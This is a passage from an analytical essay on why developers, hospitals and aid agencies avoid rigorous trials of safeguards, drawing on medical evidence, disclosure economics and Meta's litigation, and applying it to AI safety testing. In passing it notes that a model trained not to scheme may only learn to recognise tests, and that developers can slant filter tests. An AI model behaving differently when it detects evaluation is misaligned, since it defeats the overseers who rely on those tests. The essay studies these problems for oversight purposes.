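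Selection can also work in the other direction. If doctors block trials of the practices they believe in most, as the Cardiff cardiologists did, some of the worst practices may never get tested. *A Cross-Health and Human Services Initiative to Cut Wasteful Spending* (Buck, 2025) cites a review of 2,930 recommendations from the two main American heart associations, only 8.5 percent of which had the support of a large randomized trial or several small ones. For infectious diseases, the figure was 9.3 percent of 1,042 recommendations, and experts had labelled more than half of the recommendations with low-quality evidence "strong". Buck is campaigning for more government trials, but the counts come from other researchers. They suggest that an expert's confidence in a recommendation is a poor guide to how well it has been tested.

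The Microsoft figure is probably the most useful for judging how reliable this confidence is, because the teams presumably expected the features they built to succeed. Yet they were wrong about two times in three, on products they knew well. AI developers build safeguards in much the same way, often quickly and with even less feedback about whether the last one worked.

The record for AI is short and mixed. Anthropic's trap training generalized badly, while its training on advice conversations did better. Researchers who re-tested a set of published defences for AI models in 2025 found most of them weaker than first reported. These results make 95 percent confidence in an untested safeguard hard to justify, though they don't establish a failure rate for AI safeguards in general.

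### Is the safeguard a parachute?

Some measures work so obviously that nobody should run a trial of them. Smith and Pell made this point in a joke paper in the *British Medical Journal* in 2003. They searched for randomized trials of parachutes, found none, and invited the keenest supporters of evidence-based medicine to take part in one. Doctors have cited the paper ever since, sometimes to argue that a treatment they favour doesn't need a trial either.

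We don't need a controlled experiment to know that parachutes work, because their effect is enormous and immediate. Almost everyone who falls from a high-flying plane without a parachute dies, and almost everyone who jumps with a working one lives. Luck couldn't produce a difference that large, and neither could a change in record-keeping or in the kind of people who jump. The kind of before-and-after comparison that misled Connecticut's governor would be enough here.

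Few treatments have effects like that. In 2018, Hayes and colleagues found 35 medical articles that cited Smith and Pell and compared a particular practice to a parachute. Other researchers had run, started or planned randomized trials of 22 of those practices, so many people had thought such trials were possible and ethical. Trials had shown a statistically significant benefit for only six of the 22. Such an extreme comparison presumably reflected confidence that the practices worked.

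In the same year, Yeh and colleagues ran a satirical parachute trial. Their 23 volunteers jumped from aircraft parked on the ground, wearing either a parachute or an empty backpack, so the parachutes made no difference. People who strongly believe in a safeguard may allow a trial only where the safeguard hardly matters, and the trial will then make it look useless. Mather's family doctors did something similar, to a much smaller degree, when they held back some of their sickest patients. An AI developer could do the same by testing a filter only on users who seldom ask for anything dangerous.

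Some AI safeguards are like parachutes in that their effects are so obvious they hardly need a controlled experiment. If engineers remove an AI agent's only connection to the internet, it can't send emails, and they can confirm that in an afternoon. But most safeguards have to change what a person or a model chooses to do. A user can ignore a reminder to take a break, and a model trained not to scheme may only have learned to recognize tests. Such measures are likely to have partial effects, and control groups are most useful when effects are partial.

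Even when a safeguard is obviously better than nothing, a developer may not know which version is best. A company that is certain it needs a filter for dangerous requests can still compare a strict filter with a looser one, without running a test that has no filter.

### The patient-safety dispute of 2002

The closest precedent for AI safety is a debate among people who were all trying to stop hospitals from harming patients. In late 1999 the US Institute of Medicine estimated that medical errors in hospitals killed 44,000 to 98,000 Americans a year. Congress held hearings, and hospitals began looking for ways to prevent errors.

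*Making Health Care Safer*, edited by Shojania, Duncan and McDonald (2001), reviewed the evidence for about 80 safety practices for a government health agency. Some of the practices had good trials behind them, but many did not. In July 2002, the *Journal of the American Medical Association* published two commentaries on how much the lack of good trials should matter.

In *What Practices Will Most Improve Safety?* (2002), Leape, Berwick and Bates called the review "superb and groundbreaking" but thought it gave too much weight to trials. They argued that hospitals should adopt many sensible, low-risk practices without waiting for trials, because patients were being harmed in the meantime and other industries had become much safer without randomized trials.

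Their best medical example was anaesthesia. Starting in the 1980s, anaesthetists redesigned their equipment and routines around common mistakes. In *Making Healthcare Safe*, Leape (2021) credits this work with dramatic reductions in deaths. That is a before-and-after comparison, and drugs and training improved over the same years. But even a sceptic would hesitate to say that anaesthetists should have waited for a trial of each change.

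The review's editors replied in *Safe but sound*, by Shojania, Duncan and colleagues. They were less willing to rely on common sense, because a hospital that spends money and nurses' time on one safety measure can't spend them on another. Robert Wachter, who had worked on the review, was blunter a few years later, warning in a passage quoted in KevinMD's *Patient safety and the evidence* (2008) that promoting weakly supported practices in a rush to do something "diverts us from better strategies". Safety measures can also do harm, and Andrew Auerbach, a colleague of Wachter's in San Francisco, said in UCSF's *Evidence of results is key to improving healthcare* (2007) that the rest of medicine tests its innovations in stages to protect patients.

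The two sides agreed more than this suggests. In a 2005 lecture published in *The Richard and Hinda Rosenthal Lectures 2005* (2006), Leape praised Wachter's team for identifying practices that had good evidence. They disagreed mainly about what to do with the practices that didn't.

Researchers did eventually test some popular practices, including rapid response teams. These are groups of doctors and nurses whom ward staff can call when a patient starts to get worse, before the heart stops. The MERIT trial, published in 2005, found no clear benefit from the teams, although the idea seems almost impossible to argue with. Researchers randomly chose 12 of 23 Australian hospitals to introduce them. Those hospitals had a combined 5.3 cardiac arrests, unexpected deaths and unplanned admissions to intensive care per 1,000 admissions, compared with 5.9 in the others, a difference that chance could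 easily explain.

Across all 23 hospitals, cardiac arrests and unexpected deaths were lower than before the trial. A hospital with a new team and no control group would naturally have credited the team. But staff often failed to call the team when a patient met the criteria, so supporters fairly argued that the trial may have shown only that the teams don't help when staff don't call them.

The evidence on surgical checklists is harder to interpret. When using a checklist, the surgical team stops to confirm details such as the patient's identity and the planned operation.

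| Study | Comparison | Complications | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haynes and colleagues, 2009 | Eight hospitals around the world, before and after | Fell from 11.0% to 7.0% | Fell from 1.5% to 0.8% |
| Urbach and colleagues, 2014 | 101 hospitals in Ontario, before and after | 3.86% and 3.82%, no significant change | 0.71% and 0.65%, no significant change |
| Haugen and colleagues, 2015 | Two hospitals in Norway, with chance deciding which surgical departments started first | Fell from 19.9% to 11.5% | Fell from 1.6% to 1.0%, possibly by chance |

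Haynes and colleagues found very large benefits from surgical checklists, and their use spread quickly. Ontario saw almost no benefit when it introduced them across the province, but the randomized study from Norway then found a large drop in complications.

The most likely explanation is that a checklist helps when staff take it seriously and does little when they just tick the boxes. Schiff and Shojania (2021), in *Looking back on the history of patient safety*, report that Leape similarly admits checklists fell short when they reached surgeons who were less committed to teamwork. Differences in how the studies counted complications may also have contributed. One contributor to a National Academies volume on improving health care thinks the search for general truths about "what works" is misplaced, because so much depends on the setting. That goes too far, but the importance of setting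 is a good reason to test a safeguard where people will use it.

Twenty years after the report on medical errors, people in the field still disagreed about how much it had achieved. Leape writes that health care workers have saved millions of lives. Schiff and Shojania reply that no study has shown a convincing fall in harm across a whole region, and that few if any safety interventions have both strong evidence and wide use. They note that doctors sometimes override nearly all of the automatic warnings from hospital computers. Shojania had always favored more testing, so he is hardly neutral. Still, more trials would have settled some of this disagreement.

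Leape and his colleagues were right that people sometimes have to act before the evidence is in, but they were less justified if they expected common sense to identify the practices that work. People who act early can still set up a comparison. The Norwegian departments all got the checklist, but they started at different times, in random order, so Haugen and colleagues could measure its effect. Ontario's hospitals adopted checklists with no randomized control group, so Urbach and colleagues could only compare results before and after.

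AI developers are often in the position Leape described, where harm is already happening and a plausible safeguard is available. They can make his argument in good faith, and it may be a good one when the safeguard is easy to build and has few side effects. It is less convincing when the safeguard takes months of engineering or blocks many harmless requests, since those are the drawbacks that worried Shojania.

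It is hard to tell how sure developers are that their safety practices work. They openly doubt their training methods, which are also what they test most. Few comparisons have been published for release reviews and red teaming, perhaps because developers take the value of those practices for granted, or perhaps only because the practices are hard to test. A company could find out with little effort by asking its staff to write down, before each trial, how likely they think the safeguard is to work, and later comparing those estimates with the results.

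## When an honest result can only cost support

People who doubt that a safeguard works can have a different reason not to test it. If they have already promised that it works, they gain little from a good result and can lose money and trust from a bad one. Both cynical people and those who sincerely want to prevent harm face this incentive, and they can act on it without lying or hiding anything.

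### Trapped and experimental administrators

Donald Campbell, one of the two researchers who studied Connecticut's speeding crackdown, argued in *Reforms as Experiments* (1969) that most American social programmes ended with no interpretable evaluation. Evaluation was technically difficult, but he thought the political risks could often explain this on their own.

Officials usually presented a reform as certain to succeed. Since most reforms achieve less than their supporters promise, any real measurement was likely to embarrass the officials. Campbell thought most administrators were therefore wise, from their own point of view, to allow only evaluations whose outcome they could control. "There is safety under the cloak of ignorance," he wrote. The same data could show how efficiently and honestly officials had managed the programme, which gave them another reason not to collect it.

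Campbell called officials in this position trapped administrators and offered them tongue-in-cheek advice on methods that could make even a worthless programme look good. They could collect testimonials from grateful clients, preferably given directly to the staff those clients would still be relying on for help. They could take credit for the improvement that tends to follow an unusually bad year. If they ran a training scheme, they could compare the people who finished with those who dropped out, because finishers tend to be more determined and to have more stable families.

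Campbell's "experimental administrators" campaign on the importance of the problem instead of the certainty of their answer. They propose to try policy A for, say, five years and switch to policy B if nothing improves. A bad result doesn't threaten their jobs, because their job is to keep working on the problem. Campbell also wanted evaluators to compare policies rather than grade individual officials, since officials who felt threatened would find ways to sabotage the measurements.

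A head of safety who tells the board that a new classifier will stop people getting help with biological weapons is trapped if a test shows that it doesn't. One who says that people are seeking this help, and that the classifier is the first thing to try, can report that it failed and suggest something else. But that is hard to say when the board is deciding that week whether to release a model. Campbell's officials could admit doubt and still start their programme, whereas a developer that admits doubt about a safeguard may have to delay the product.

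### How a credible estimate can shrink a budget

Lant Pritchett, an economist who had spent about a dozen years at the World Bank, turned a similar idea into an economic model. Pritchett (2002), in *It pays to be ignorant*, set out to explain why governments and aid agencies so rarely evaluate their programmes rigorously. The main characters are advocates, who believe in a programme and want as much money for it as possible. They need support from three kinds of people:

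- Core supporters, who back the programme almost regardless of the evidence, either because they care deeply about the cause or because they have a stake in it, such as a supply contract.
- A middle group, roughly the general public, who will pay only if they believe the programme is effective enough.
- Hard-headed economists, who set a high standard and accept only rigorous trials as evidence.

An advocate with a limited budget can either pay for a rigorous trial or run a pilot and spend the rest on publicity. Publicity raises the middle group's opinion of the programme, while a trial replaces that opinion with a measured effect, which may be smaller than the group had assumed.

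Suppose core supporters will give $2 million whatever happens, the middle group will give $6 million as long as it believes the publicity, and the economists will give $2 million only if a trial has a good result. Without a trial, the programme gets $8 million. A good result raises this to $10 million, and a bad one cuts it to $2 million. If the advocate thinks a good result has probability *p*, the expected funding with a trial is 2 + 8*p* million dollars, which is more than $8 million only if *p* is above 0.75. An advocate who is 70 percent confident expects $7.6 million with a trial, and so would expect to raise more without one even if the trial were free.

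A trial can reduce support for a programme even when it shows that the programme works. If the publicity promised that children would gain a year of schooling and the trial finds a gain of two months, the middle group may withdraw its money, even though two months might be well worth the cost. Exaggerated claims therefore make an honest measurement riskier for a moderately good programme. Advocates of extremely effective programmes, such as vaccination, have much less to fear from trials.

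The advocate may also believe that the $6 million does more good in this programme than it would anywhere else. Risking that funding by running a trial can then seem irresponsible, so even an advocate who wants to help people still has an incentive to avoid one.

Pritchett also thought that advocates of different causes would protect one another. Someone who leaks a rival programme's bad results can expect the same treatment later, so the safest message for all of them is that aid works and needs more money. Ruth Levine, writing in Boston Review, observed that an aid agency gains nothing from being the best at learning from its errors if its peers behave no better. She added that agencies reward staff for starting projects and spending money, and often divert evaluation budgets to the projects themselves. Those habits would lead to few trials even if nobody feared the results, so the shortage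 of trials isn't enough to show that Pritchett's explanation is right.

According to a blog published by Oxfam, Pritchett vehemently criticized the later enthusiasm for randomized trials as a "thin" kind of accountability, though he still wanted agencies to focus on results.

### The arithmetic of persuasion

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) shows the incentive in its simplest form, using the example of a prosecutor and a judge. The prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty, and the judge will convict only if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor chooses what to investigate but must report the results, whatever they are.

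The prosecutor example also applies to an AI developer. Suppose an audience supports the developer if it believes there is at least a 0.5 probability that a safeguard works. An honest test always reveals whether the safeguard works. A slanted test is one the developer designs to win as much support as possible.

| Audience's belief before any test | Chance of support with no test | With an honest test | With the best slanted test |
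|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 100% | 70% | 100%, no better than no test |
| 0.3 | 0% | 30% | 60% |

An audience that initially puts the probability that the safeguard works at 0.7 already supports the developer. An honest test has a 70 percent chance of finding that the safeguard works, in which case the developer keeps that support, and a 30 percent chance of finding that it doesn't, in which case the developer loses it. Without a test, the developer is certain to have support, so no test design can improve its chances.

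An audience that starts at 0.3 withholds its support, so the developer has nothing to lose by running a test. An honest test wins support 30 percent of the time, but an easier test can raise that to 60 percent. If 30 of 100 safeguards work, the developer can make the test easy enough that all 30 pass, along with 30 of the 70 that don't work. Half of the 60 that pass then work, so a pass raises the audience's belief to 0.5, which is just enough to win its support. The developer can't do better than 60 percent, because at least half of the safeguards that pass must work for a pass to win support, and only 30 work.

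The audience knows how easy the test is and draws the correct conclusion from a pass, but it gains nothing from the test. Without one, it would reject all 100 safeguards and be right about 70 of them. With the slanted test, it is right about the 40 that fail and only 30 of the 60 that pass, for the same total of 70. With an honest test, it would be right about all 100.

A developer could slant a test of a filter by using only blunt requests for dangerous information, not the disguised ones attackers write. Many bad filters would then pass along with the good ones. *Test Design*, a paper about sellers who choose how to have their goods certified, finds that simple pass/fail tests are likely to dominate such a market, and that a higher pass standard would make the market work better.

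The example leads to two predictions. The most trusted developers will test least, and doubted developers will test but will choose the test themselves.

Both predictions depend on the audience giving its support only once its belief passes a threshold. If support instead rose in proportion to belief, a test would make no difference on average. An audience that starts at 70 percent belief would have a 70 percent chance of ending at complete belief and a 30 percent chance of ending at none, which averages to the same 70 percent. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that revealing nothing is best for the persuader when each extra bit of belief is worth less than the one before, as it is for a company that loses heavily from a little doubt and gains little from extra praise. Full disclosure is best when each extra bit is worth more, as it is for a start-up that needs near-certainty to win its first hospital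 contract.

The example also assumes that the developer has the same doubts as its audience. A manager who is 95 percent sure of a safeguard, but faces an audience that is only 30 percent sure, expects to pass an honest test 95 percent of the time and the slanted one about 97 percent of the time, so slanting the test gains little. A company that claims to be certain, faces a sceptical public and still chooses an easy test may be less certain than it claims, or it may just have picked the cheapest test.

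Finally, the prosecutor has to report the result. Kamenica and Gentzkow think this is a fair approximation when outsiders can see that a study is under way and can check its results. They give the example of tobacco companies commissioning outside research on smoking. A company could limit how precise the research was but might find it hard to suppress the findings. Many AI developers' internal tests don't meet these conditions, because nobody outside knows they are happening.

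### What silence should mean

Suppose a developer can keep its results secret but can't lie about them, perhaps because an outside auditor would check any figures it released. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately showed why, in theory, staying silent about a disappointing result shouldn't help.

In a simple example, each developer's safeguard gets a test grade from 1 to 5, each grade is equally common, and everyone knows that every developer has run the test. If all the developers stay silent, the public will assume an average grade of 3, so those with a 4 or a 5 do better by publishing. The remaining grades are 1, 2 and 3, which average 2, so developers with a 3 publish as well. The average then falls to 1.5, and developers with a 2 publish too. Only developers with a 1 have no reason to publish, so the public should treat silence as a 1. Economists call this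 process unraveling.

Real audiences don't reason this far. *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2015) tested the theory in a laboratory with 324 people. In each round, one player saw a secret number from 1 to 5 and either revealed it or stayed silent, and the other player guessed it. The first player earned more when the guess was high, and the second earned more when it was accurate. About 95 percent of players with a 4 or a 5 revealed it, as the theory predicts. But most players with a 2 stayed silent and earned more by doing so, because guessers tended to overestimate hidden numbers.

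After 45 rounds, players who got no feedback still did not fully distrust silence. Telling them late in the session how often people revealed each number didn't fix this. Only players who learned the true number after every round came to behave as the theory predicts. Chatbot users almost never get that kind of feedback about a safeguard, so they will probably be too trusting of a company that says nothing.

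Even a perfectly logical audience can't treat silence as proof of failure if it doesn't know whether a test took place. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, studied the similar puzzle of why managers withhold information such as earnings forecasts even when releasing it wouldn't harm the business itself. Dye's explanation is that investors can't be sure a silent manager has a forecast to release.

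Suppose, using the same grades, that 50 developers have not run the test and 50 have, with ten of the tested developers at each grade. The untested developers would average a 3. If the tested developers with a 1 or a 2 stay silent, the silent group contains those 20 and the 50 untested developers, and its average is about 2.6. A developer with a 2 is therefore better off silent, and one with a 3 is better off publishing. The unraveling stops there, and outsiders can't tell the developers with bad results from those that never ran the test.

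The obvious remedy, making developers publish every result they have, can backfire because a developer that runs no experiments has no results to publish. This possibility goes back to *The Economics of Quality Testing and Disclosure* (Matthews and Postlewaite, 1984), which studied sellers that can test their products for free.

Suppose that an audience's belief of 0.7 in a safeguard is worth $10 million to a developer, that complete belief is worth $11 million, and that any belief below 0.5 is worth nothing. Suppose also that testing is free and disclosure is voluntary. The audience knows that any sensible developer would run the test, since it could publish a pass and earn $11 million, or keep quiet about a failure and hope to keep its $10 million. The audience therefore treats silence as a failure. The developer ends up testing, and it earns $11 million the 70 percent of the time that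 the safeguard passes and nothing the other 30 percent, for an average of $7.7 million.

Suppose the law requires developers to publish every result. If a developer is silent, the audience knows that it has not run the test, so the audience's belief stays at 0.7. The developer can keep its $10 million by not testing. In this case, the public learns nothing from a rule meant to inform it, and the developer does better than it did without the rule. A trusted company might therefore have good reason to support a law that requires disclosure but not testing.

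In practice tests cost money, and Polinsky and Shavell (2006) study this case in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*. More firms pay for tests if they may stay silent about bad news, but then the public hears only the good results. Requiring firms to publish every result solves that problem but leads fewer of them to test. Either rule can be better for the public, depending on how much testing the duty to disclose discourages. Requiring the test itself would avoid this tradeoff, at least where someone can specify a good test. The comparison also changes if firms must pay for the harm their products cause.

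### An AI developer's audiences

A developer needs support from regulators, customers, investors and its own staff, and these groups start with different beliefs and respond to different things.

Whether regulation encourages testing depends mostly on what happens when there is no evidence. If a company may release a model unless somebody finds a problem, it starts above the threshold, like the developer whose audience believes 0.7. If it must first show that a safeguard works, as drug companies must show that a medicine works, it can't release the model without a test. The same managers could avoid trials under the first system and be keen on them under the second while caring just as much about safety.

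Customers vary in how they would react to a bad result. Parents who chose a chatbot for its child-safety filter might leave if a trial found that the filter did nothing. Someone who uses the same chatbot to write code may never think about the filter, and would stay either way. If most customers are like the programmer, the company has little to gain or lose from the trial's result.

Investors may see a failed safeguard as a warning of scandals or delayed releases. But they are also paying for the safeguard, so they should want to know if it is a waste of money.

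Pritchett's model seems to fit best inside the company. The safety team is the advocate, and the executives are the middle group. The team needs engineers, computing power and sometimes permission to delay a launch, and it has to persuade executives who could spend those resources on something else. OpenAI's safety researchers were in roughly this position when they weren't sure how hard to press the product team for break reminders. If such a team ran a trial and the reminder failed, the executives might fund a better one, or they might decide that reminders are pointless and give up on them. A researcher who expects the second reaction could sincerely believe that leaving the safeguard untested is safer than testing it.

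Some evidence suggests that developers worry about how safety findings will look, though it concerns publishing rather than testing. *On closed-door AI safety research* collects accounts from current and former staff. Steven Adler, formerly of OpenAI, said he had met resistance on several projects when publishing research that drew attention to extreme risks. Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher, said the company published most of its research on such risks, but acknowledged that he might be unusually good at ignoring pressure. Former Google DeepMind researchers told the *Financial Times* in 2025 that the company had become cautious about papers that made its Gemini models look worse than their rivals, including on safety. Anthropic researchers described a freer policy of publishing safety work even if it hurts the company commercially, though not all of the work is published.

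These are a few people's impressions, and some of the post is explicitly speculative. It also gives more innocent reasons for not publishing, such as lack of time and the danger of helping attackers, and suggests that these probably explain most of the unpublished work. Some companies may even hide good results. The post cites a study in which people at self-driving car companies described safety knowledge as a competitive advantage. If AI developers think the same way, outsiders can infer even less from a company's silence, because the company may have a safeguard that works well and not want its rivals to copy it.

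### What pushes the other way

The public record doesn't fit the two predictions very well. Anthropic has built much of its reputation on safety, so it should be among the developers with the most to lose from an honest test. Yet it published the poor results of its training on traps. DeepSeek had no such reputation to protect, and its report on V3 included no safety tests. DeepSeek's customers may not have been choosing models on safety, in which case it had no doubters to win over. But almost any company's lack of testing could be explained this way, so the predictions are hard to refute without independent evidence of what each company's audiences care about.

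Anthropic was presumably open partly because many of its researchers want to know the answer and want other people to know it too. Unlike the prosecutor in the example, who cares only about convictions, people who work on safety usually care whether their safeguards work. Anthropic also had a better method to announce at the same time, like Campbell's experimental administrator with policy B ready. *On closed-door AI safety research* reports a former OpenAI policy researcher's remark that it is much harder to publish a problem without a solution. If this is typical, outsiders will hear about failed safeguards mainly after a company has replaced them, and seldom while it still relies on them.

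Competitors can also expose a firm's bad news. In *Testing by Competitors in Enforcement of Product Standards*, Plambeck and Taylor (2015) point out that firms have an incentive to test one another's products for safety violations, because a violation can get a rival's product blocked from sale. They find that a regulator can rely on this testing when there are a moderate number of competitors, each selling good products under a well-known brand. The leading AI companies seem to fit this description well. The paper also finds that a regulator's own routine testing can crowd out testing by competitors.

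But this only works if there is a standard to violate and a penalty for violating it. Rivals can send a competitor's chatbot thousands of dangerous requests and count the refusals, but they can't run the same model with its safeguards off or see whether the competitor's release reviews catch anything. And companies that all have weak safeguards may prefer to leave one another alone, as Pritchett's advocates do.

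Repeated dealings should also help. A regulator or large business customer that works with a developer for years can learn what the developer's silence usually means, as the laboratory players did when they saw the true number after every round. A developer that expects this has a reason to volunteer bad news early, so that people believe its good news later. But this learning depends on finding out the truth fairly often, and the harms that matter most are too rare to provide much feedback.

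A developer's most dependable reason to test its safeguards anyway is probably that it doesn't want to waste money. A useless safeguard costs as much to run as a good one, blocks some harmless requests, and leaves the company exposed to the harm it was supposed to prevent. These problems exist whatever outsiders believe about the safeguard, so a developer that fears publicity could test in private, keep the safeguards that work and replace the ones that don't.

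The appeal of a private test depends on how likely a bad result is to leak and how much the company would lose if it did. Suppose finding out that a safeguard is useless would save a company $20 million, and public knowledge of the failure would cost it $100 million in lost support. If there is a 30 percent chance that the safeguard is useless, a decisive private test saves $6 million on average. If bad results leak 10 percent of the time, the expected loss from leaks is 10 percent of 30 percent of $100 million, or $3 million, so the test is worth running if it costs less than the remaining $3 million. At a 20 percent chance of a leak, the saving and the loss cancel out. That break-even point doesn't depend on how likely the safeguard is to be useless, because a higher chance of failure raises the saving and the loss in the same proportion. Leaks and lawsuits exposed some of Meta's private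 studies, so other companies have reason to think the chance of exposure is not small.

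## Test results as evidence in court

A company that tests a safeguard privately may later have to disclose the result. If someone sues over a harm, American courts let the plaintiffs demand the company's relevant internal documents, a process called *discovery*. If a study found a problem, the plaintiffs can use it to show that the company knew.

A company may have to pay more if it knew its product was dangerous. VandeHei and Allen (2026) write in *Behind the Curtain* that candour is "good for safety but terrible for litigation." They explain that product liability depends on whether a danger was foreseeable and whether the company knew of it. Punitive damages, which are meant to punish the company and are added to the victim's compensation, depend on whether it knew of the danger and sold the product anyway.

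Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, is the best-documented case. Much of the evidence comes from documents chosen by people suing or criticizing the company, so it matters who makes each claim and whether a court has accepted it.

### Two studies at Meta

In November 2019 the company announced that it was testing hidden like counts, known internally as Project Daisy, to relieve the pressure teenagers feel about how many likes they get. The results are among the documents that Frances Haugen, a former employee, leaked in 2021. Instagram users who had the feature cared less about likes and thought the change was good for them and for others. But Instagram's revenue fell by about 1 percent, plus or minus 0.9 percentage points, and clicks on adverts fell by a similar amount. In a smaller Facebook test in Australia, teenagers again responded well, while older users had never worried much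 about likes.

Meta's researchers tentatively recommended launching the hidden-likes feature on Instagram. They called this a judgment call because the findings did not strongly support a launch, and they also cited enthusiasm from policymakers, the press and academics. They recommended dropping the feature on Facebook, where only about one user in twenty was a teenager. The Instagram launch was due in March 2020, but the feature arrived in May 2021, as an option that users had to turn on. Instagram explained that some people had found hidden likes helpful and others annoying.

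Project Daisy tested hiding like counts as a safety feature and measured both its effect on users and its cost. The benefits were modest enough that reasonable people could have decided either way. But a plaintiff's lawyer could use the same study to argue that the company knew hiding likes helped teenagers, knew what it would cost, and left the feature off. Even a good result can be used against a company that doesn't act on it. *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) reports that Meta agreed in August 2026 to hide like counts for teenagers by default, more than six years after the test.

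In 2020 Meta and the survey firm Nielsen ran the other study, Project Mercury, to measure what happened when people stopped using Facebook. People who stopped for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison, according to internal documents quoted in Insurance Journal's *Meta Buried 'Causal' Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (2025).

American school districts suing Meta allege that it then stopped further work and declared internally that the "existing media narrative" about the company had tainted the results. They quote one researcher who said the study did show a causal effect on social comparison, and another who worried that Meta would look like the tobacco companies if it kept quiet. Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, said the company stopped the study because its methodology was flawed, and that the plaintiffs rely on cherry-picked quotes.

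The flaw appears to be an expectation effect. People know whether they have left Facebook, so researchers could not blind the study. Anyone who had read that Facebook was bad for them might expect to feel better without it, and report that they did. This weakens a study that relies on questionnaires, but researchers could address it by asking people beforehand what they expect, comparing giving up Facebook with giving up another app that has an equally bad reputation, or measuring sleep as well as mood. Outsiders cannot tell from the decision to stop whether Meta stopped because of the flaw or because of the finding.

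Neither study shows a company refusing to test a safeguard. However, the school districts also allege that Meta blocked tests of safety features it feared would harm growth, according to Carrier Management. Meta disputes the allegations. If this one is true, Meta's motive was commercial rather than legal.

### After the leak

The *Wall Street Journal* began publishing stories based on Haugen's documents in September 2021. Soon afterwards, Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wrote in an email to two senior colleagues that Apple "doesn't seem to study any of this stuff". He wrote that Apple had not created "a staff or plethora of studies" on the tradeoffs in its approach, and that this had "worked surprisingly well for them".

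The quoted passage of the email only describes Apple and includes no instruction to cut research, though 9to5Mac's *Zuckerberg on why Meta should do less safety research* understandably treats the email as a proposal to do so. Zuckerberg also complained that Meta attracted more criticism because it reported more child sexual abuse material, which made the problem look worse on its platforms. An AI developer that installs a better monitor has the same reason to worry that its problems will look worse.

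The evidence about Meta's lawyers is stronger. Engadget's *Meta lawyers tried to block internal research showing teen harm, judge rules* describes a ruling by Judge Yvonne Williams of the Washington, DC Superior Court. Williams found that, to limit the company's liability, the lawyers had advised employees to "remove," "block," "button up" or "limit" parts of internal studies on harm to teenagers. Conversations with a lawyer are normally confidential, but not when a client uses them to further a crime or fraud, and Williams ordered Meta to hand over four documents from 2022 and 2023. Meta replied that these were routine discussions and that nobody had deleted or destroyed any findings. Williams was deciding whether Meta could withhold documents and did not rule on whether it had harmed anyone.

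Cayce Savage, a former Meta employee who was the only researcher assigned to young users of its virtual reality headsets, makes broader claims in *Questions for the Record for Cayce Savage*, written for a US Senate committee. Savage alleges that Meta's lawyers rejected some topics as too "sensitive" or "risky", including what kinds of harm children were experiencing. The lawyers also allegedly rewrote survey questions, removed information from reports and controlled who could read them. Meta says that its lawyers only give advice and that research leaders decide what to study. It also says it has approved almost 180 studies of safety and well-being in virtual reality since 2022. Savage answers that an approved study may never take place, and that the number is little evidence of which questions researchers could ask.

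Both could be right about the facts. A cautious legal department does not need to stop all research if it can steer researchers away from the few questions whose answers would do the most damage. A count of studies, or of an AI developer's published papers, would not show such steering.

### What the courts have decided

On 24 March 2026 a New Mexico jury found that Meta had broken the state's consumer protection law by failing to protect minors from sexual predators and by misleading the public about safety. The jury imposed $375 million in penalties. The next day a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube liable for harm to a 20-year-old woman who said their addictive features had hooked her as a child. Harvard Gazette's *Social media firms lost two bellwether cases, but future remains unclear* puts her damages at $3 million. Punitive damages brought the total to $6 million, the figure in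 Law360's *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*.

It is hard to tell how much Meta's own research contributed to its court losses. In a CNBC report, *Meta's court losses spell potential trouble for AI research, consumer safety*, Vanian (2026) writes that Brian Boland, a former Facebook executive who testified in both trials, thought the internal findings seemed to contradict what Meta told the public. But jurors also saw emails and presentations, which a company will still have if it cancels its studies. Cancelling them may even make its position worse, since an email expressing a wish for fewer studies, or legal advice to restrict one, can become evidence.

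By late 2026 the main cases stood as follows:

- **Los Angeles.** In June the judge refused to overturn the verdict, as MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026) reported. Both companies had said they would appeal.
- **New Mexico.** In August a judge ruled that Meta had contributed to a public nuisance and ordered it to pay another $567 million. Gil (2026), in *Meta Officially Ruled a 'Public Nuisance'*, puts the total at $942 million.
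- **The other states.** Later that month Meta settled with 52 attorneys general for up to $17.1 billion, about $5 billion of which depends on whether its rivals accept similar terms. Meta admitted no wrongdoing. Claims by individuals and school districts continue, so the settlement didn't resolve the allegations about Project Mercury.

The $42 billion in *Meta's $42B in penalties is a warning to AI* (Olson, 2026) also includes a $25 billion penalty from a separate case over Facebook's privacy practices. Legal experts expect an appeal court to reduce that penalty.

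### Measured but not disclosed

Discovery has also revealed how much social media companies know about their own safety tools. *Measuring Risk* (Chapman and Steinberg, 2026), a report for the Knight-Georgetown Institute, compares internal documents from the American lawsuits with the risk assessments that Meta and TikTok publish in Europe. EU law requires large platforms to take effective measures against serious risks, but the published assessments mostly list the measures without showing that they work. For example, TikTok reported that 2.6 million EU users had filtered out hashtags or keywords, which could indicate success or failure.

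TikTok had much more useful numbers in its own files. The table shows how many users had each screen-time tool between January 2024 and January 2025.

| Tool | Share of users |
|---|---|
| Daily time-limit reminder | 77–91% |
| Screen-time breaks | About 1.5% |
| Sleep reminders | 0.7–1.8% |

TikTok had turned the daily reminder on for everyone in 2023, which probably explains most of the difference. According to another internal document, 0.62 percent of minors had turned on TikTok's "take a break" videos. Meta had correctly predicted that 99 percent of teenagers would not use its optional break reminders.

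According to an expert for the plaintiffs, TikTok ran A/B tests of its screen-time tools and found that they cut minors' use by about 10 minutes on weekdays and 15 at weekends. The plaintiffs also quote a TikTok executive as saying the company could accept a 5 percent drop in time spent by groups such as minors and excessive users. The heaviest-using tenth of teenagers spent more than four hours a day on the app, so for them 5 percent is about 12 minutes. If this account is accurate, TikTok ran a controlled trial of a safety feature partly to make sure that it didn't reduce use by more than the company would accept.

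Chapman and Steinberg caution that the released documents mostly support the plaintiffs' arguments, and that the companies have not had a full chance to respond. Many of the statistics are also undated. Even so, the companies did measure whether their safety tools worked, and they left the results out of reports that were supposed to describe how they were reducing risk.

### Are AI developers cutting back?

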